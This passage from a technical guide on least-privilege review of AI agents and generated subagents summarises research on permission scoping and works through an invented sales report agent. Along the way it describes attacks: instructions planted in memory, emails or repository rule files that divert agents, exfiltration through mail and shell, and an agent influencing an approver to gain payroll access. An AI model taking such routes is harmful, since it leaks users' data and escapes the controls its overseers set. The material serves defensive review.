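- **Resource access control.** Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), where ρ(*b*) is *b*'s role and τ gives the resources that the role may use. In words, *b* can reach nothing outside its role's set.

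The paper's explanation of the termination rule lets a parent stop any of its descendants, but the formula lets it stop only its direct children unless it is the main agent. A reviewer has to decide which version the system should follow. The memory rule makes sense only for inherited memory, since a child that inherits none still has its own task message. The resource rule depends on the role's set of resources being right. If a reporting role includes a mail tool that no report needs, the agent satisfies the rule and still has too much access.

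Cai and colleagues found four kinds of failure. They demonstrated all four on OpenClaw, then compared its design with those of two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero.

| Failure | Rule broken | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child inherits all its parent's memory, whatever its task | Memory isolation | Demonstrated | Less exposed, because a child starts from a prompt for its role |
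| A child receives tools that its role does not call for | Resource access control | Demonstrated | Applies, but harder to exploit |
| A child keeps working from context that the parent has since corrected | Memory isolation, extended over time | Demonstrated | Applies |
| An agent stops a sibling, meaning another child of the same parent | Termination scope | Demonstrated | Does not arise, because neither supports session-based subagents |

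A malicious instruction in a parent agent's memory can reach its child agents, which may have enough tools to act on it. Removing the instruction from the parent does not remove it from children that are already running, so a reviewer who corrects a parent should also list its running children and correct or stop them.

The researchers reproduced the failures in OpenClaw with models from five other vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. This supports their view that the problem lies in the framework and that changing the model will not fix it. The demonstrations do not show how often the failures happen in ordinary use, and the researchers had turned on command-line access, which let OpenClaw's agents do more. They attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero mostly to missing features, so a later version of either that adds session-based subagents could need a new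 review.

### Why single permissions can look safe

The sales report agent's file access and mail tool are riskier together than apart. Microsoft gives the broader example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. The agent can combine data from all four and take actions that nobody approved as a whole, even though each connection may look low-risk. *Authorization Architectures* lists how to limit combined access among the main unsolved problems in its field.

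*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds the power to approve. An agent may have no access to a sensitive file but be able to grant another agent access to it. A review that covers only the files each agent can open would miss that power.

Parisel represents agents as points in a graph and draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second, either by writing to a resource that the second can read or by exchanging messages with it. Parisel counts messages as influence in both directions because even a reply to a simple request can contain instructions.

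The method keeps only arrows that span a large enough distance in the organisation. The distance between two resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest organisational unit that contains both resources and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so D is 1. If F is 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For two agents that share a resource, the method finds the largest distance between any resource the first can write and any resource the second can read, then compares it with a threshold that the organisation sets.

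An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents along the arrows can do. Parisel flags a pair of agents in any of three cases:

- One agent can approve the other's access and can also influence it.
- One agent can approve the other's access, and the other can influence the approver.
- One agent can influence the other, and their combined reach covers two areas that policy requires the organisation to keep apart.

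The paper's invented company has an example of the second case. A requesting agent writes evidence that a deciding agent reads, and the deciding agent can release a resource to the requester. Each agent's reach is about 0.22, below the individual limit of 0.5, but the method still flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision about its own access.

The threshold can hide nearby risks. For example, the method drops the arrow back from the deciding agent because it spans only about 0.014, even though the link is real. For a small system, a reviewer can set the threshold to zero and keep every arrow. The distance also doesn't reflect what an agent does to a resource, so reading a file counts the same as deleting it.

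Parisel has not tested the method on real systems. The method also does not model the order of events or conditions on approvals, so an arrow on the graph may represent something that could never happen. A flagged pair needs a closer look, but the flag is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

### Example – The sales report agent as a graph

The weekly sales report agent still has its original grant of 40 files, five tools and the right to create subagents. Suppose that one of the 37 unrelated files is a list of access requests. A second agent, the access agent, reads the list and can give other agents access to the payroll files. Suppose also that the shell can use the network, and that the report agent can send mail to anyone and write anywhere in the folder.

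The graph for this example includes files and outside services as well as agents, so that it also covers a single agent that can both read private data and send it out.

| From | Through | To |
|---|---|---|
| 40 files | Read file | Report agent |
| Web pages | Web fetch | Report agent |
| Report agent | Send mail | Any email address |
| Report agent | Web fetch | Outside web servers |
| Report agent | Shell | Outside servers, and any file the login can open |
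| Report agent | Right to create subagents | A subagent, possibly with the same tools |
| Report agent | Write file | Access request list |
| Access request list | Read file | Access agent |
| Access agent | Power to approve | Payroll access for the report agent |

The reviewer starts at each sensitive file and follows the arrows to see whether they lead outside the company. Any of the 37 unrelated files can reach an outside address in two steps, through the report agent and then its mail tool. Removing the mail tool closes that route but leaves the routes through web fetch, the shell and a subagent.

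Limiting what the agent can read is more effective. If its file permissions cover only the 3 spreadsheets, the agent has far less to send out. But that change does little if the shell can still open every file the login can access, so the reviewer also has to restrict or remove the shell.

The last three rows show how the agent could reach payroll data, which its grant does not mention. The agent can write to the request list, which the access agent reads, and the access agent can then give it payroll access. This is Parisel's second case. Restricting the write tool to the report's destination closes this route, again only if the shell and any subagents have the same limit. A human check on payroll approvals would also help.

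Each row should name the exact permissions behind it, such as the write permission on the request list and the access agent's permission to read that list. A second reviewer can then check each link without redoing the whole analysis.

### Checklist for a repeatable review

1. Record the product version, the definition file that loads and its hash. Add the parent session's permission mode and whether the agent runs in the foreground or background.
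2. List the tools the agent has after the platform applies its defaults and filters. Mark every tool that can write files or run commands.
3. For each tool, record who or what approves a call and which arguments the agent may use. Test each limit with a forbidden but harmless request.
4. Record what data each tool can return and whether outsiders can put text into it.
5. List what the agent can pass to subagents, including conversation history and tools. Check whether any of them could have wider access than the agent itself.
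6. For each connection, write down whose login the outside service sees.
7. List every route to the network, including the shell and MCP servers.
8. Record what memory the agent inherits, what it can save, and who or what reads those notes later.
9. Record what ends the agent's run and what can restart it. Note any commands that may continue afterwards.
10. List the agents it can create, message or stop. Compare the results with the three invariants.
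11. Draw the links between files, agents, approvers and outside services. Trace every path from sensitive data to an exit, and from the agent to anyone or anything that can approve its access.
12. Give the record from step 1 to a second reviewer, who repeats steps 2 to 11 without seeing the first list. Compare the two lists and test any entry on which they differ. Repeat the review whenever the permissions, the product version or the connected agents change.

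## Working out which permissions the task needs

After listing everything an agent can reach, a reviewer decides which entries its task needs. Many of them may be unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) had more privileges than they needed.

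A reviewer can find unneeded permissions by listing the operations the task requires and looking for the smallest set of permissions that covers them. This takes little effort, but some tasks have no single smallest set. The reviewer can also remove a permission and check whether the agent still completes the task, which requires a safe copy of the agent's environment and a good test of its work.

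### Sufficient and minimal grants

An operation is one thing an agent can do through a tool or service, such as reading a calendar event. Suppose a task requires a set of operations T. A grant F contains some permissions, and its authority A(F) is the set of all operations that those permissions allow. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* uses these terms to define sufficient and minimal grants exactly:

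- F is **sufficient** if T ⊆ A(F) (all of T lies within A(F)).
- F is **minimal** if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant G has A(G) ⊊ A(F) (A(G) is only part of A(F)).

These definitions compare what permissions allow, regardless of their names or number. A grant that lists only a shell may still allow every command the agent's login can run. The reviewer should therefore use a generated agent's effective authority as A(F).

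The definitions do not include a method for finding T. The methods below take it from the agent's plan, the wording of the user's request, or labels written by a test's designers. If that source is wrong, the resulting grant will be wrong too.

### Computing a grant from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates small sets of permissions for agents that use online accounts such as Gmail and Slack. These services mostly use OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. The user approves one or more scopes, and each scope allows a fixed set of methods, the individual calls a program can make to the service.

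MiniScope first reads the service's public documentation to find out which methods each scope allows. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first scope below the second. Scope names can be misleading. For example, in Google Calendar, the scope for reading events in general allows fewer methods than the scope for reading only public events.

The agent then submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. Many calls can run under several different scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best combination. MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem with whole-number answers:

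minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), such that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 otherwise. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows.

If each scope's cost is the number of methods it allows, the program can miss a minimal grant because it counts shared methods twice. Suppose a task needs methods *a* and *b*. Scope P allows *a*, *x* and *y*, scope Q allows *b*, *x* and *y*, and scope R allows *a*, *b*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The program picks R, which has a cost of 5, over P and Q, which have a combined cost of 3 + 3 = 6 but allow the same methods except *z*. Counting each method once would correct this, and Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost.

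The researchers also asked language models to choose scopes for the same plans. Three commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. The models did worst on services with many overlapping scopes and on tasks involving several applications. However, the study counts any sufficient grant that scores worse than MiniScope's as over-privileged, so some of the mismatches may have been minimal grants made up of different scopes.

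The same calculation can be used to check a finished product. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their listed tools needed, and found excess permissions in six cases. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when it needed only 32. The scopes allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that raised its total from 27 methods to 45. These figures date from 2025, and the vendors may have changed the connectors since.

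MiniScope finds the smallest grant that covers the plan it receives, whether or not the plan fits the request. If a malicious email causes the agent to add a deletion step, the grant will include permission to delete, and the user has to notice that permission and refuse it. A reviewer who uses this method on a generated agent should first compare the plan with the original request.

### Deriving permissions from the request

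A scope usually allows a type of action with any recipient or amount. PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth*, works out the exact calls a request implies. For example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

Chase's server receives the request, which the user has signed so that the agent cannot alter it. A language model on the server translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then keeps only the parts of the program that affect the payment. The resulting rule allows one transfer to the Citi account, for a quarter of its balance, if that balance exceeds $1,000.

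Citi signs the balance it returns and records where the figure came from, so the agent cannot invent a balance. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301 or to send the money to someone else, Chase asks the user.

In tests, PAuth sent all 634 unrelated or altered calls to the user for a decision. With the original wording of the requests, 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks ran without interruption. PAuth asked the user about the other 29, whose requests left out details or pointed to information elsewhere, such as instructions in a file. After the researchers rewrote some of the requests, all 100 tasks ran without interruption.

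The same problem would arise with the sales report agent. If the request is to email the report to a named address, PAuth can restrict the email to that address. But if the request is to email everyone on a list stored in the folder, PAuth cannot derive the recipients from the wording, so it would prompt the user.

The method assumes that the request is clear and that the model translates it correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it can be unclear how to divide a task into permitted calls, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. This matters particularly for generated agents, because the generator writes their task messages. If the generator has added "and email a copy to the supplier", permissions derived from that message will include the email. The reviewer should derive the permissions from the user's own request instead.

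### Ranking permissions on a ladder

Another approach gives every permission a privilege level and prefers the lowest level that is enough for the task. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels, from 0 for observing to 4 for bulk or administrative control. Its benchmark covers email, online shopping and file systems. In the first part, the model chooses one of 20 Skills for a request, and the right answer is the lowest-level Skill that can do the job. In the second part, the model already has a Skill and chooses tools for it. The benchmark ranks sets of tools first by the highest level in the set and then by the number of tools.

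Each of the ten models chose too powerful a Skill, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5–52.7% of cases. This failure rate was 3.3–16.7% when the request made the necessary authority fairly clear, and 75.3–87.3% when the wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed. A reviewer who finds excessive permissions should therefore check the request for loose phrases such as "sort out my inbox".

Li and colleagues' failure rate leaves out answers with too little privilege, so it does not support their claim that the models' failures always went towards more privilege. In the tool test, Claude Opus 4.7 chose exactly the right set in 26.1% of cases, was counted as failing in 47.4%, and chose too little in the remaining 26.5%. The test also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even a low-level one.

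Ranking permissions on a ladder makes automatic scoring easy, but it imposes an order even on permissions that have no natural one. FORTIS avoids this problem by using an inventory in which each request has only one lowest-level Skill, which real services don't guarantee.

### When there is no smallest grant

*Incomparable Minima* examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It generated tasks by grouping related operations from the tables, then listed every minimal grant for each task. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had more than one minimal grant, as did 3.2% of the Google tasks built from related methods.

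An agent can have several minimal grants because it could do the job in different ways, but here there were several even though the operations were fixed. This happens when two permissions each cover the task and each also allow something the other does not. The percentages describe tasks generated from the tables, so real agents may have this problem more or less often.

One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

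| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change data | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

If the main danger is that the agent will leak data, the reviewer may prefer `bigquery` because it reaches less. The other scope can change less, so it may be better if the main danger is damage to data. Its "read-only" name is not a guarantee, however. The study inferred which methods change data mostly from the type of web request they use, so the reviewer should look at the 61 methods before relying on the name. A solver that counts only methods, as MiniScope's does, would choose `bigquery` without presenting the other option.

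In Microsoft Graph, an application that lists and creates permission grants can use either of two permissions. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation), while `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` gives access to 11. Neither includes everything the other allows. Microsoft rates both at level 4, its highest, so a reviewer who saw only the ratings could not tell which one reaches fewer endpoints. In the two main types of access that the study examined, Microsoft gave both permissions the same rating in 67.4% and 74.4% of such pairs.

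A company can sometimes remove the dilemma by creating a narrower permission. Suppose the file store that holds the 3 sales spreadsheets offers either read-only access to the whole folder of 40 files or read and write access to chosen files. The first option exposes 37 files that the sales agent does not need, and the second lets it alter the sales figures. If someone copies the spreadsheets to a separate folder each week and gives the agent read-only access to that folder, the agent can read only the files it needs and cannot change them.

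### What the models chose, and what to show a reviewer

*Incomparable Minima* also tested how six models, each from a different vendor, chose from lists of grants. In the main test, the lists mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and the models had to pick the grant that gave the least additional authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but they picked the grant that allowed the fewest operations in only 74.1%.

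The study then compared the choices on four measures: operations allowed, operations that change data, services reached, and access to administrative functions. In 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Nearly all of these choices would still have received a perfect score on an ordinary test for over-privilege. A grant can be minimal and still be worse on these measures, because the better grant allows some operation that the minimal one does not.

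In a separate test in which every option was minimal, the models chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. These tests gave the models a list of sufficient grants to choose from, so they do not measure how often a model that writes its own request asks for too much or too little.

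The study recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For each one, the reviewer should see:

- how many operations it allows, and how many of them change data
- which services it reaches
- whether it includes administrative functions
- what it allows that the other options do not.

The last item is the most useful for a particular agent, because it describes the actual differences, while the counts give only totals. The reviewer should also record the reason for the choice. If the reason was to prevent leaks, for example, someone can reconsider the choice when the agent loses access to email.

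### Removing one permission at a time

A removal test does not require anyone to list the operations in advance. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find suspicious instructions in repository rules, the files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. In the paper's example, the request is to rename a function without changing what it does, but the project's rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first.

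Aletheia tests the rule in five steps:

1. A language model turns the instructions in the rule file into typed permissions, each with an action and a resource. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside computer. Further checks look for permissions that the model invented or missed.
2. Aletheia builds a sandbox with all of these permissions, plus a fixed set for ordinary work such as editing the source files. The rule file cannot add anything to the fixed set.
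3. For each permission, it builds another sandbox without that permission and checks that the agent really has less access.
4. The agent attempts the same task in every sandbox. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the project and includes the original rule file, so the agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive.
5. The same tests check the result of every run. They come from the task and not from the rule file. Otherwise, the file could define a successful upload as part of the job.

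If C is the full sandbox and C⁻ᵖ is the sandbox without permission *p*, the permission is unnecessary for this task when:

C passes, C⁻ᵖ passes, and A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C)

The third condition prevents a common mistake. Suppose the rule file lists permissions to read both the archive and the whole directory that contains it. If Aletheia removes only the first permission, the agent can still read the archive through the second, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needed the archive.

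A rule with *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, so the upload example takes four. Each removal starts again from the full set.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Testing a harmless file took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Shi and colleagues do not give the time or cost for the attack files.

The perfect detection rate comes from an easy case. Every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs little beyond the fixed permissions, so almost any extra permission an attacker requests will be unnecessary. Detection would be harder if the task involved uploading files, because an attack could then use permissions the agent needs.

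### Adapting the test to a generated agent

Aletheia tests the permissions that a rule file requests. A reviewer has to change several parts of its method to test the permissions granted to a generated agent in the same way.

The reviewer can read permissions directly from the grant, without having a model extract them from prose. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system in which each call that creates a subagent has separate fields for the subagent's role, subtask and requested permissions. The reviewer can use those requested permissions as a starting list and should add every permission the agent inherits.

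Aletheia has a fixed set of permissions for ordinary work, which it never removes. With a generated agent, those may be the permissions that need review, so the fixed set should contain only what the agent needs to run at all.

Someone other than the generator should write the tests, using the user's original request. Otherwise, a generator that has wrongly inferred that the report must be emailed could write a test that requires an email.

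Each run needs fresh copies of the files, a mailbox that doesn't deliver messages, and test accounts for outside services. If the agent can create subagents, each restriction must also apply to them.

The agent's instructions should stay the same in every run. If the reviewer removes the mail tool and also deletes the sentence about sending mail, they can't tell which of the two changes affected the result.

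### How to interpret a pass or a failure

If the sandbox works properly and the test is thorough enough, a single pass shows that the agent can complete that task without the missing permission. A test that checks only whether a sales report exists will pass a report with the wrong total, so a spreadsheet the agent needs may seem unnecessary. The test should check the output's content and, where it matters, that the agent changed nothing else.

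A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent might have failed anyway. Suppose an agent completes its task in 80% of runs even with every permission granted. If a reviewer removes five unnecessary permissions in turn and runs the agent once without each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The reviewer would then probably keep a permission that the agent does not need. Repeated runs with and without the permission give a fairer comparison. They can also show that a permission makes the agent more reliable even though it can complete the task without it.

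Permissions that can replace each other cause a different error. If an agent has two editing tools and needs only one, the removal test will correctly show that each is unnecessary when the other is present, but a reviewer who deletes both breaks the agent. After the individual tests, the reviewer should remove all the apparently unnecessary permissions together and run the task again. If it fails, restoring them one at a time will show which combinations work. If more than one minimal combination works, the reviewer has to choose between them.

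Rare but legitimate work needs its own test cases. In response to Aletheia's three false positives, Shi and colleagues suggested testing each rule file on tasks that cover its intended use. For a generated agent, the reviewer can ask the user what happens when the year ends, a file is missing or a figure looks wrong. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging a control by how often it blocks legitimate work and how much it burdens users, as well as by how many attacks it stops.

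The test also treats the whole task as a single unit. If an agent needs a permission only for its first step, removing it from the whole run will still make the task fail. *CreepScope* (2026) makes a related distinction between correct authorisation at one point and least privilege over a permission's whole life. For a long task, the reviewer can repeat the test and revoke the permission once the step that uses it is complete.

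### Checking whether the user authorised the action

A removal test cannot show whether the user wanted the agent to take a particular action. *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) checks Agent Skills for this as well as for necessity. It treats a sensitive action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it.

In one example, a Skill analyses a code repository, collects information about the computer and sends a report to an outside address. These actions are legitimate if the user asked for all of them, but excessive if the user asked only for a local summary of recent changes. A reviewer therefore cannot approve a Skill once and assume that its permissions suit every later request.

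SkillScope maps the steps in a Skill's instructions and code, and the dependencies between them. It marks actions that seem unrelated to the Skill's stated purpose, then uses the map to generate tasks a user might plausibly request. For each task, it checks whether the request authorises the suspicious action and reruns the Skill without that action. SkillScope removes or disables the action itself, whereas Aletheia blocks a permission and leaves the instructions unchanged.

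On 200 human-labelled Skills, SkillScope had an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that combines the share of problems a test finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 Skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 (9.6%). SkillScope can also rewrite a Skill so that a suspicious action runs only when the request requires it. This reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in that test still succeeded.

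The generated tasks may not match what people ask for, and the system cannot detect behaviour that appears neither in the Skill's files nor during a run. An authorisation check is still worth adding to any removal test. If an agent needs the payroll file to finish a report, the test will confirm the need, but somebody still has to decide whether this user may give the agent that file.

### Example – Removal tests on the sales report agent

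In the invented example, the reviewer tests the agent with all its original permissions. The employee confirms that the agent only has to save the report in the right place. The tests check that the totals match known answers, that the file is at its destination and that no other file has changed. The agent passes all 20 runs.

The reviewer starts with the shell, because the agent could still use it to reach files and the web after losing those permissions. Without the shell, the agent passes 13 of 20 runs and adds up the columns wrongly in the other seven. If the shell made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 240 chance of all seven failures falling in the runs without it, so the reviewer concludes that the agent needs help with arithmetic.

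A calculator can provide that help with much less authority. With a calculator in place of the shell, the agent again passes all 20 runs. The reviewer uses this as the new full grant and removes the other permissions one at a time, from both the agent and any subagents:

| Permission removed | Runs passed out of 20 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the 37 other files | 20 | Unnecessary in these tests |
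| Web fetch | 20 | Unnecessary in these tests |
| Send mail | 20 | Unnecessary in these tests |
| Right to create subagents | 20 | Unnecessary in these tests |
| Write file | 0 | Keep, but limit it to the report's destination |
| Access to the 3 spreadsheets | 0 | Keep as read-only |

The reviewer then removes the first four together and limits the two that remain. The agent passes another 20 runs. It keeps read access to 3 spreadsheets, write access to the report's destination, the two file tools and a calculator.

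After seeing the result, the employee mentions that the first report in January also includes corrections from a fourth file. None of the test runs covered January, so the reviewer adds a January case. It fails under the new grant and passes when the agent can read the corrections file. The grant still excludes the other 36 files. Because the agent needs the corrections file only once a year, the reviewer can either grant access permanently or have the agent request it each January.

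## Limiting what the generator may grant, and approving the rest

Removal tests reduce the sales report agent's permissions to what it needs, but the generator may give the next agent a shell and a mail tool again. Most teams don't have time to test every generated agent this way, so they can instead limit the permissions the generator may grant to any agent, and ask a person to decide only when an agent needs more.

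### The basic rule

A ceiling is a limit on grants that someone sets outside the generator and that the generator cannot raise. A generated agent's authority must lie within both this ceiling, C, and the authority of its parent:

A(child) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ C

Without the parent's limit, an agent that cannot read the payroll files could create one that can. Without the ceiling, a generator running under an administrator's login could give a reporting agent all of that login's rights. Attenuation means passing on authority so that each step can only narrow it.

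A generator that serves many people often has a login with access to more data than any one of them may see. The user who requested the agent should therefore count as a parent too. Otherwise, an employee could gain access to payroll by asking for an agent that reads it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose checking every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it.

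Software can make this comparison without a language model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count it among the checks that need only stored records and a fixed procedure, so instructions in a malicious document cannot change the result. But the check covers only recorded authority, so it will miss inherited rights that nobody listed.

The ceiling also has to be stored where neither the generator nor its agents can edit it. If they can change it, perhaps by using a shell to edit a settings file, it doesn't limit what the generator can grant.

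### Boundaries and tokens

Cloud platforms already let administrators limit the permissions a login can have. In Amazon Web Services, an administrator can attach a permissions boundary to a login, which can then generally use only the permissions that both its own policy and the boundary allow. The administrator can also require every login that the generator creates to carry the boundary, and forbid the generator to remove or edit it. In some cases a resource can bypass the boundary by granting access directly to a login, so the reviewer should test the boundary with a harmless request that it should block.

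Some tokens enforce attenuation themselves. One design, the macaroon, which Google researchers and others published in 2014, works as follows:

1. A service issues a token with a code that it computes from a secret key.
2. Any holder can add a restriction, such as "only these 3 files". The holder computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, then passes on only the new one.
3. The next holder cannot work back to the old code, so it cannot remove the restriction.
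4. The service uses its key to recompute the whole chain and checks every restriction.

A parent can still pass on its original token without adding any restriction, and a narrow token doesn't help if the child can also find a broader one on disk.

OAuth token exchange, a 2020 standard, can show who is acting for whom. A program presents the user's token and the agent's token to an authorisation server. The server can return a token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the current actor, so the service that receives it can log both. If that agent delegates to another, the next token can list the earlier agent as well. The standard does not require each new token to carry narrower permissions than the last, so the server's policy has to enforce that.

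Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth works poorly for long chains of agents, because each delegation may need another nested token and a token's contents can't change after the server issues it. They prefer delegations with conditions that the system checks at every request, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "may edit proposals but not budgets".

### Why a combination can fail when every permission passes

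The sales report agent's original file access and mail tool would pass the subset check if the ceiling allowed both, but together they could leak a confidential file. Two subagents could also leak it if one reads the file and passes a summary to the other, which has the mail tool.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, address this by limiting the data as well as the agent. Every value, such as a file's contents or a summary, carries a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* combines values x₁ to xₖ into a result *y*, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them allow:

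B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is a further limit that the operator sets for the tool. In one of the paper's examples, salary data may appear only on the user's screen, while public news may go anywhere. A summary of the two can therefore appear only on the user's screen. Rewriting the summary repeatedly would not change this, because intersecting the sets of allowed destinations never adds a destination.

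ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools. It cannot trace an output to the specific text in the model's context that led to it, so it applies the strictest budget in the context to everything that follows. An agent that has read a salary file may then be unable to send an unrelated email. This approach wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, and resetting the context budget between tasks reduced that to 20%.

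In the main test, five models each ran 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones three times. Attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs without ChainCaps and in 0–4.8% with it, and the models still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used routes that the proxy could not fully monitor, such as a script that the agent wrote first and ran later.

These results depend on the manifests, the files in which an operator declares what each tool reads, where it can send data and what limits apply. Jiang and colleagues compared manifests of different quality:

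| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor manifests let most attacks through and also blocked half the legitimate work. A generator that writes a tool's manifest is in effect setting its own limits, so a person should write or check the manifest.

A ceiling can also forbid combinations directly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* applies a rule that Meta published in 2025, under which one session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send data out. The session keeps each property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent may remember what it read. Subagents inherit the properties, so the two subagents above could not split the work to avoid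 the rule. The rule is simpler than tracking each value, but it blocks more. For example, a developer who wants to move private code to a public repository would need an exception.

### Sending only expansions to a person

An agent may need another permission partway through a task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model can propose permission changes but cannot approve them. The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and suggests updates as the agent gathers more information. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing email to only one recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

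An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares each proposed set of rules P′ with the current set P. If P already allows every call that P′ allows, written A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the update takes effect automatically. If P′ allows any additional call, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

For example, the January run of the sales report agent requests read access to the corrections file, and the same update limits its write access to a single report.

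| Tool | Current rule | Proposed rule | Call that only the proposed rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | The 3 spreadsheets | The 3 spreadsheets and the corrections file | Reading the corrections file |
| Write file | Any file in the reports folder | The January report only | None |
| Calculator | Any sum | Any sum | None |

For the writing tool, the solver searches for a path that is the January report but lies outside the reports folder. No such path exists, so that change only narrows the agent's permissions. For the reading tool, the solver finds the corrections file, which the agent could not read before. That one new call makes the whole update an expansion, even though the agent loses access to far more files than it gains. The generator could submit the two changes separately so that the narrower writing rule takes effect immediately.

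Progent's introductory overview describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls, which would miss a swap like this one. The formal definition and the algorithm do catch it, so anyone rebuilding the method should follow those.

The solver cannot check whether the first set of rules allows too much, and every later narrowing starts from that set. Progent therefore lets an organisation add fixed rules, which it checks before the task's own rules. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined rules can never allow more than the fixed ones. But in their algorithm, a call that the fixed rules do not mention passes to the task's rules, which may allow it. A team that wants a firm upper limit in Progent should write it as prohibitions, such as "no mail to addresses outside the company", and should also prohibit any tools that agents must never use.

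On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted to divert agents into harmful actions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with only Progent's first set of rules, and 1.0% with the full system. The 1.0% rate did not depend on human judgement, because every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

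Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make. The share could be higher for agents whose work is less predictable than a benchmark task.

### Limits that follow the task

A ceiling for a whole job role still leaves most permissions unused during any one task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how many permissions a second, task-based limit would remove. The study uses 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, and labels each task with the permissions it needs from a list of 15.

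The system first removes any permission that the department may not have. A classifier then predicts from the task description which of the remaining permissions the agent needs. Noyan weights each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measures how much of the total weight of all permissions is removed. The department limit alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

The second figure includes permissions that the classifier should have left in place. A small model trained for the job withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, did so in 11% but granted more unneeded permissions. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for automatic enforcement. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs, averaged over permission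 types) should be at least 0.90. No tested setting of either model met both conditions.

When the classifier withholds a permission the agent needs, the task fails or someone has to approve adding it. If this happens in 21% of tasks, a company running 200 agent tasks a day would face about 42 of these cases daily.

Noyan also tested fixed bans on certain combinations of permissions. They added no measurable benefit while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The system checked each task's whole set of permissions before the task began. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer permissions and should apply while the agent is running.

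An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much, so, as with PAuth, the classifier should work from the user's original request and not from the generator's task message.

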